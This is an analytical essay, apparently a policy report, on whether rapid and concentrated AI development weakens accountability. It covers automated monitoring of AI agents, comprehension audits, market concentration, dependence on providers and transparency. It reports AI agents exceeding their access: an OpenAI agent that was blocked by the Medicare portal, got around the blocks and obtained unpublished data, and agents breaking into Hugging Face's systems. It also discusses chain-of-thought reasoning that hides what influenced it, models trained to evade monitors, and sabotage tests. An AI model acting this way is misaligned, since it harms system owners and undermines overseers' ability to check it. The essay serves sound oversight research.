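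Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. The company's earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement. But human engineers wrote the code in that test, so it doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes. Claude may overlook the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it.

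Anthropic has since published figures for research too. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a starting figure of 1 per cent in March. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. This is one level below full autonomy on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work. Both the code and the research figures come from Anthropic, whose own models rated the research.

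Supervision at this scale is largely automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated checks, and passes about 50 of them to people.

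This is an extreme form of checking by risk. Reviewing fifty cases a week might be enough if the system reliably ranks the most dangerous ones first, but far too few otherwise. To tell which is true, reviewers need to know how many dangerous cases the system misses, which they can't learn from the number it catches.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a company's monitoring misses sabotage by AI systems. The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment and count how often the monitoring caught it. A high detection rate would be reassuring, though planted sabotage might not resemble real sabotage.

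This is one of fourteen measures they suggest for tracking automated AI research and its effects. One of their main concerns is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, since a company with plenty of capable reviewers may assign them all to building new products.

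Automation can widen or narrow the gap between development and review. It widens the gap if AI produces more work than people can check, makes hard-to-spot errors, or leaves researchers without the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. It narrows the gap if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do or frees researchers to spend more time on review. AI agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

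Another of the fourteen measures compares how often AI-produced work is defective under different levels of oversight. If the software company had counted defects separately for changes that people discussed, approved without comment or never opened, it would have a much better idea of what the lost reviews would have caught.

### Comprehension audits

A monitor can confirm that an AI agent did nothing forbidden even if no person understands what the agent built. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Claude can "lead" a project under a supervisor who corrects and approves its output without understanding it. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. If that happens widely, people could become less able to review work as the amount of it grows.

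Their remedy is the comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it before telling the team. The team then gets short notice to attend a meeting much like a doctoral thesis defense. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but must answer the questions themselves.

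The auditor expects the team to know thoroughly the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its choices, and to have a reasonable grasp of the results. This knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone can answer each important question. The team does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must halt every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team fills the gaps in its knowledge. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

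The number of audits does not have to grow with the amount of research. If a fraction p of all projects would fail an audit, then auditing n projects chosen at random will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers are about the same for a thousand projects as for a million, so a fixed group of auditors could discover that a company no longer understands much of its own research. They would miss most individual mistakes, because they would never look at most of the work.

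Bodkin and colleagues consider several objections. Teams might cram for the meeting, which is why they get little notice. Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access, so it would be better if the company could not choose its own auditor. Researchers might become scapegoats for systems they could not control, so the proposal forbids using the results against individuals. That protection may be hard to maintain, since colleagues will know whose answers stopped a release.

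Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company, or shown that teams that pass would make fewer dangerous mistakes. People can understand a design thoroughly and still overlook its flaw. Auditors may find it easier to get access, though. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, but neither company has promised to let the evaluators test what its staff understand.

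### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people who worry about speed confuse invention with use. New AI methods may appear every month, but turning them into useful products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise production around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. On this view, institutions have time to adapt, and many jobs will come to consist of supervising AI, which would undermine the assumption that review capacity stays fixed.

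The evidence from the software company partly supports them. The chief technology officer's announcement changed little by itself. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and nearly doubled only after about nine months of use. In the company's older code, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues consider the company unusually well suited to AI, so most others would probably have moved more slowly.

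Still, ten months is quick compared with the decades that electrification took, and automated review overtook human review at the company within months. AI has also spread rapidly among programmers elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 47 per cent of developers used AI tools every day. In the 2026 survey, which He and colleagues cite, the figure was over 70 per cent. But programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can test much of the result immediately, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast courts or benefits offices will change.

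Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, warns that governance and evaluation methods are struggling to keep pace with AI. This is a general judgement by its editors and does not show that any particular institution lacks the time to adapt. A benefits agency, for example, can usually decide when to adopt a tool, so if it adopts one before it can check the results, the speed of AI research is only part of the explanation.

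Slow adoption gives much less protection against harm that starts inside an AI company. The developer is the first user of its own model, so there may be almost no delay between invention and use. Bodkin and colleagues note that companies used Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them to the public, and that recent serious incidents involved unreleased models. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better ordinary security would probably limit such damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but the victim has not adopted anything, so it cannot gain time by delaying adoption. If a law requires review only before public release, the regulator may have no right to examine the model until after it has caused harm.

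## Dependence on a few providers

Adopting AI slowly also does little to protect an organisation whose provider sets the timetable. According to premise 3, this is because concentration makes providers hard to leave or penalise.

### How concentrated the markets are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives extra weight to large companies, so the leader in this example has 40 per cent of the market but accounts for more than half of the index. Since 2023, US competition authorities have treated a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

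The result depends on how one defines the market. The table uses estimates by Epoch AI for chips, the market analysts Synergy Research Group for cloud computing, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures for business use of language models. Each index value is a minimum because it leaves out the smaller companies.

| Market | Definition and date | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Computing capacity of the world's AI chips, by designer (Epoch AI, January 2026) | Nvidia over 60% | Over 3,600 |
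| Cloud computing | Worldwide spending on rented computing infrastructure (Synergy, third quarter of 2025) | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | At least 1,410 |
| Business use | Companies' spending on language models (Menlo, December 2025) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, and shares of spending on language models can change greatly within a year.

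The market for frontier models has no agreed definition because the models that count as frontier keep changing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* counts business relationships reported in public documents between November 2022 and October 2026. Among 1,204 companies with ties that involve AI models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85 per cent of the ties. The concentration index for this group is only 360, compared with 540 for chips and computing. But these figures count relationships, not revenue, so a month in which Nvidia sells a customer a million chips counts the same as one in which a start-up sells ten. The researchers expect shares of revenue to show more concentration.

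The paper also concludes that concentration is rising, but its figures only partly support this. The share held by the top tenth of companies has grown, but the index has fallen. Both can happen when many small companies enter the market, because the top tenth then includes more companies, even if none of the largest has gained market share.

### The cost of leaving and the power to complain

Market shares do not measure how hard it is to leave a provider. Cloud computing has the lowest index in the table, yet the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switched provider each year. Some of those who stayed may have been satisfied, but Marciniak points out that customers adapt their data, working procedures, security arrangements and staff skills to one company's products, and would have to redo much of this work to switch.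 Giving up the service altogether is also hard if staff have lost the skill of doing the task themselves.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation serves badly can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and readier to complain first. Organisations usually listen more to customers who could leave, but exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and state support allowed the railways to survive the loss.

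Dependence therefore has two parts, the cost of leaving and the inability to complain effectively. Suppose the benefits agency would have to spend £900,000 to replace its summarising tool, including new tests, retraining and several months of running both tools. If it expected to use the replacement for three years, switching would save money only if keeping the current tool cost over £300,000 a year more than using a rival's. The provider can let the service deteriorate up to that point without losing the customer. If replacement cost £90,000, the limit would be £30,000 a year.

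This calculation leaves out the claimants. When the tool omits a sentence and a woman loses her benefit, she bears most of the cost, so the agency may have no financial reason to leave its provider even if leaving is cheap. A rule that made the agency compensate people for wrongful refusals would give it one.

Complaints are most effective when they come from customers the provider would not want to lose. An agency that pays £2 million a year has little influence over a provider with revenue in the tens of billions, but fifty agencies would have more if they bought as a group and threatened to leave together.

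### Technical, financial and expert dependence

The agency's dependence is technical, because its work would stop or suffer without the provider's product. Organisations can also depend on a provider's money or knowledge.

AI companies often depend on one another financially. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* documents a 2023 agreement for Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, whose models Amazon also sells through its cloud service. In February 2026, press reports disagreed on whether Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI would be nearer $20 billion or $100 billion, so outsiders could not tell how large it was. That November, Debjani Ghosh of the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog warned of companies that fund, supply, buy from and validate one another. According to the news agency ANI, she does not call this fraud, but she thinks it makes real demand hard to distinguish from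 money circulating among the same companies. Financial ties could also discourage criticism, because an investor that exposes a fault in a company's model may lower the value of its own stake.

Expert dependence arises when an institution needs a company's specialists to understand that company's product. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government is cutting its expert workforce. An agency without its own specialists has to trust much of what a supplier tells it. A regulator in that position may also come to share the industry's view of what needs regulating.

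Caputo sees this as the latest form of an old problem. In 1887 Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways, an industry that judges and legislators could not master quickly enough. Judges and legislators then found it hard to check expert bodies. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one technical case that when he got confused, he went with the agency.

Caputo thinks AI could make it easier for courts and legislators to oversee agencies, by letting them search enormous records at little cost. He also proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. Under his proposal, an update that in effect changes the rule an agency applies should require a new legal procedure, which would give a benefits agency a legal reason to resist updates on its provider's timetable. But if a court used a company's model to examine an agency's use of the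 same model, it would only exchange dependence on the agency's experts for dependence on the provider.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled it for every customer three days later because of a government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*.

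The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that other companies' models could do the same without a workaround. It then trained a filter that it says blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce endorsed the filter. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted US organisations.

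Customers had no notice and no say in the decision. Those who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too, so having several sellers of the same model did not protect them. The harm was probably small, because hardly anyone could have come to rely on the model within three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Losing a model after two years of use would be much more disruptive.

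The case counts against premise 3 as it applies to governments. US officials imposed a severe consequence on a leading provider within days of a launch, and they had specialists who could test the remedy. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not stop its researchers' findings from coming out. But the officials did not explain themselves to the people who lost access, and customers in other countries could not vote for or against the government that made the decision.

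### OpenAI and Cursor

The rocket company SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, as its contract let it do after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cutoff on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying any future models. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them.

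Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. Developers could still have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. A co-founder of Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

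The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and also gets the more capable ones, in return for stronger protections on how it uses them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind, and repeats unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

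Cursor was in a position to leave, and one of the world's richest companies backed its complaint. It is not known whether either advantage led to the agreement. A small software firm with all its traffic on one model would have had neither, and could have faced the same clause with eleven weeks to rebuild its product. OpenAI was also trying to hold a customer to account, since it justified the cutoff by its duty to ensure that people used its models within its terms. A provider that customers cannot easily replace can enforce safety rules more effectively, but it can also use that power against a competitor. Because the agreement is undisclosed, outsiders have little way to tell which happened here.

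### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department began over contract terms. The company prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. The department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department ordered staff on 6 March to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

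Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that on 27 August a judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the department's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the company's technology. Anthropic could easily have cleared this up, she found, if it had been able to respond. The department needed the company's expertise to understand the product correctly, but did not ask for it.

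On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would breach its terms. The Department of War worried that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether this fear was reasonable. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but did not think they mattered under this law. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

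Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably rehear the case.

The department could leave its provider and punish it severely. But leaving seems to have been difficult, since a military with an enormous budget was allowed up to 180 days to remove a product it considered dangerous. The department's contractors had to comply whether or not they shared its concerns.

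The dispute also suggests that a government's dependence on a provider does not always weaken accountability. Anthropic's terms limited what the government could do to its own citizens. People who fear mass surveillance may welcome that limit, while those who think elected officials should direct the military may resent a company for setting it. The protection was fragile because it was part of a private contract, and the department could look for a supplier without such terms. A law against the surveillance would have applied to the department whichever model it used.

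### When everyone uses the same model

Dependence also affects people who have never dealt with a provider. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same model or very similar ones, so they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they all follow the same model, the chance is 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 people who apply to all three, the number rejected by all three rises from eight to 200. Each employer still rejects 200 people, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would notice no difference.

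Employers' decisions were never fully independent, because employers read the same school grades and share many prejudices. Some applicants also deserve rejection everywhere. The increase caused by a shared model is therefore likely to be smaller than 25-fold, and only the increase in wrongful rejections matters for accountability.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can be worse off too when they share an algorithm. In their mathematical model, two employers choose in turn from the same applicants, each using either a shared algorithm or its own, slightly less accurate, judgement. If both use the algorithm, the second employer takes the next applicant from the same ranking, mistakes included. Its own judgement might have picked out a good applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low. Under some conditions, each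 employer does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so even careful employers can together make worse hires than if both had relied on their own judgement.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested for the effect by comparing how often every system failed the same individual with how often this would happen by chance. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. When systems shared an underlying model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Deployers that buy from the same provider will therefore not necessarily make the same mistakes.

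Buying from different providers does not ensure different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. The researchers also examined hiring and found effects in line with the theory of monoculture.

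More accurate models make fewer mistakes overall, so a person may still be less likely to suffer one. But if one model makes a mistake about her, the next is less likely to disagree with it. This also weakens a common safeguard, in which a deployer uses one company's model to check another's output. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

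### Whether rivalry gives a real alternative

The leading companies do compete. Menlo estimates that OpenAI received half of businesses' spending on language models in 2023 and Anthropic 12 per cent, but that Anthropic was ahead by the end of 2025. Many customers must have switched, or at least spent new money elsewhere. Prices have also fallen faster than companies with secure monopolies usually cut them. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (words or parts of words) between November 2022 and October 2024.

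Customers can also use open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these were a few months behind the frontier. This gap may matter to a company that sells coding tools, but a benefits agency that summarises medical letters does not need the latest model. The agency's tests take sixteen weeks, so an open model of similar ability might be available by the time it had approved a leading company's model.

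An open-weight model also gives the agency control that it could not get from a provider. The agency can keep the same version for years, without updates it hasn't agreed to. An order like the one that shut off Fable 5 would not disable copies already on the agency's own machines. But the agency would need engineers to run the model, and it would probably rent the computers from one of the large cloud companies. If the model left out a vital sentence, nobody outside the agency's staff might have a duty to help.

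Competition among providers gives a deployer a real alternative if it has money, expertise and a task that several models can do. A deployer whose procedures fit only one product has less choice, and one that needs the most capable model available and cannot wait for others to catch up has almost none.

The person affected usually has no choice of model. A woman whose disability benefit depends on an automated summary cannot take her claim to another agency, so she can only appeal. Competition among providers helps her if the agency listens to appeals like hers and switches providers in response.

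Hirschman warned that competition can help companies ignore complaints. If every product has the same fault, dissatisfied customers keep switching, and each company gains about as many as it loses. No company then has much reason to fix the fault, and customers waste effort on switching when they could be demanding a better product. This could realistically happen with AI models because their errors are correlated. If one employer's model wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can apply to another employer, but this helps only if the second employer's model doesn't make the same error.

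## Opacity of models and of the companies that build them

A job applicant rejected by two employers can rarely find out whether both used the same model. Employers seldom name their suppliers, and suppliers do not publish complete lists of who uses their models. According to Premise 4, company secrecy and the complexity of the models cause such gaps in information, but this supports the argument only if rapid or concentrated AI development makes the gaps worse.

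### Four sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and spam filters: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning itself.

Both companies and governments keep secrets. A provider may refuse to tell customers what data it used to train a model, and a benefits agency may hide from claimants which answers on a form lead to a fraud check. In both cases somebody has the information, so disclosure would solve the problem.

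Disclosure is much less useful to people who lack technical knowledge. If the benefits agency gave a claimant the complete code of its summarising tool, she would probably learn nothing from it, and her lawyer and the judge might not either. They would need an expert to explain the tool, preferably one who does not work for the company that made it.

Even experts can be unable to explain a machine learning model's decisions. A simple spam filter may block a fraudster's letter by adding up small scores for thousands of words, none of which amounts to a reason such as "a stranger is promising money". Large language models are much harder to interpret, so people could not learn from a model's published weights why it left a sentence out of a medical summary. Disclosure helps only indirectly, by letting outsiders test the model on cases they choose.

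A fourth source of opacity is frontier companies' internal use of unreleased models. Regulators, customers and possible victims may not know that such a model exists, so they cannot ask what it is doing. The company could tell them, but only an early warning would help, because a model can harm outsiders before it is released, as Hugging Face found.

Speed and concentration affect some kinds of opacity more than others. Rapid releases make it harder to build technical knowledge, since an expert who has studied one version may have to start again with the next. Internal models matter most when a few companies have systems well ahead of anything outsiders can examine.

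### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

It is easier to measure how much companies disclose than how well anyone understands their models. In October 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues began measuring disclosure with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores the developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. They hoped publishing the scores would encourage companies to disclose more.

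The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Each has a definition and notes on what a company must disclose to earn the point. In the first edition, 32 indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 covered the model itself, including its risks and whether outsiders had evaluated them; and 35 covered how the company distributes the model and how people use it. The researchers let companies dispute their scores before publication.

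| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers collected | Original | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | Original | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six | Revised | 41 | 95 |

Average transparency scores rose in 2024 and then fell, but the three editions of the index did not measure quite the same thing. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked companies to report on every indicator and let them include information they had never published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the 2024 rise to this change. Each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024,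 partly because the researchers had asked for it.

In 2025 the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Because the indicators changed, a company's score could fall without the company becoming more secretive. For example, a company that scored 60 one year and disclosed the same facts the next would score 40 if the new edition replaced 20 indicators it satisfied with 20 it didn't.

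Comparing each company's scores across years removes the effect of new entrants, but not of new questions. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company submitted a report in 2024 and not in 2025, which may explain some of the drop. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it took part in both years, while Amazon's fell by only two. The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but it withheld them in 2025.

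These scores give little support to the idea that concentration produces secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which are far from dominant, scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, possibly because business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which a consumer or a benefits claimant usually cannot.

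The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its energy use as for letting outsiders test its model for risks. Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Many publish test results without enough detail about the method for others to repeat the tests. A forum investigating a wrongful refusal of benefits would most need information about use and effects, and a middling total score could hide the lack of it.

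### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text gives developers one way to follow how a model reaches a result without interpreting its weights. If an agent writes that it intends to get around a login page, a person or another AI model reading the text as it appears may be able to stop it in time.

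A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of how it reached an answer, but not necessarily a faithful record. Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. When the hint led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change its answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

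OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol overall to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore behave better while becoming harder to check. Outsiders then have to place more trust in the developer, whose own tests supply most of the evidence of better behaviour.

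OpenAI still describes readable reasoning as a core research goal and concludes that auditors also need other methods. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

Astra's design has added to the worry. It uses "looped Transformers", according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). A looped model runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work without producing text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the steps in a model's work, though they did not necessarily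 think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

If the experts are right, competition can make models more opaque even when no company wants to hide anything. A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable may have to accept a less efficient product, and it has less reason to accept that if its rivals don't. This is some of the better evidence that a race between developers adds to the complexity described in premise 4, although so far it is a fear about what competitors will do. Concentration could help here, because a few developers can agree on a standard more easily than hundreds can.

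### The Medicare portal

An unreleased OpenAI model caused a breach in Australia that the government did not learn about for almost three months. In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the model as an agent and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The agent sent requests to a website where Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, provides statistics for researchers. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site blocked some of these requests and that the agent then got around the blocks. It obtained internal file names and unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government called the impact minor.

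The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened, with times given in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in some reports) | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
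| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | OpenAI, because the agency did not see the email until the next afternoon |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirms the flaw and takes the site offline | The agency and Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| 19 September | The responsible minister's staff inform the prime minister's office | Senior ministers |
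| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent had used it. Apparently nobody knew for about the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the agency took five more days to read the email, confirm the flaw and shut the site. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it too.

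A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also blamed staff for seeing the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

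Nobody had difficulty identifying the actor. By 12 August OpenAI knew that its own model had broken into a government website, and Parliament could have called the company to a hearing that month had it known about the intrusion. OpenAI chose when to tell the government, and its email was the first description of what the agent had done. The agency then had to check that description against its own logs. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament that such notice was at their discretion.

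OpenAI still faced some accountability despite the delay. It answered questions in public, and Kwon told the committee that it had since reported another incident, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Legal consequences look unlikely. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, though HeadTopics is a news aggregator and so weaker evidence than the documents. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. His government plans a bill next year that would require companies to report such incidents.

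Speed and scale help explain why OpenAI took so long to notice the breach. The company found it by searching billions of evaluation and training runs, far more than staff could read, and by October it was spending over $500,000 a day on the search. Speed and scale do not explain the 29 days of silence, which was OpenAI's choice. Dependence played no obvious part, since the agency did not rely on OpenAI for the portal. A smaller developer might not have been able to afford the search, in which case the government might still not know about the breach.

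### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Training methods may be expensive to develop, and companies might invest less in developing them if every discovery immediately became public and rivals could use it for free.

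The security argument for withholding information is that some facts help attackers more than they help the public. Criminals could immediately use a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards, while most customers could do nothing with it. Software engineers face the same problem with ordinary security flaws, so they usually tell the software's owner privately and publish the details after the owner has had time to fix the flaw.

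That practice justifies keeping a flaw from the public for a while, but not from the owner. In the Medicare case, it would have been a good reason for OpenAI to tell Services Australia privately in August. The commercial argument for secrecy has a similar limit, because a company can protect its methods from competitors and still show them to a regulator, a court or an embedded evaluator who has a duty of confidence. The public would have to trust their judgement, which is a real loss, but at least one forum outside the company could ask questions.

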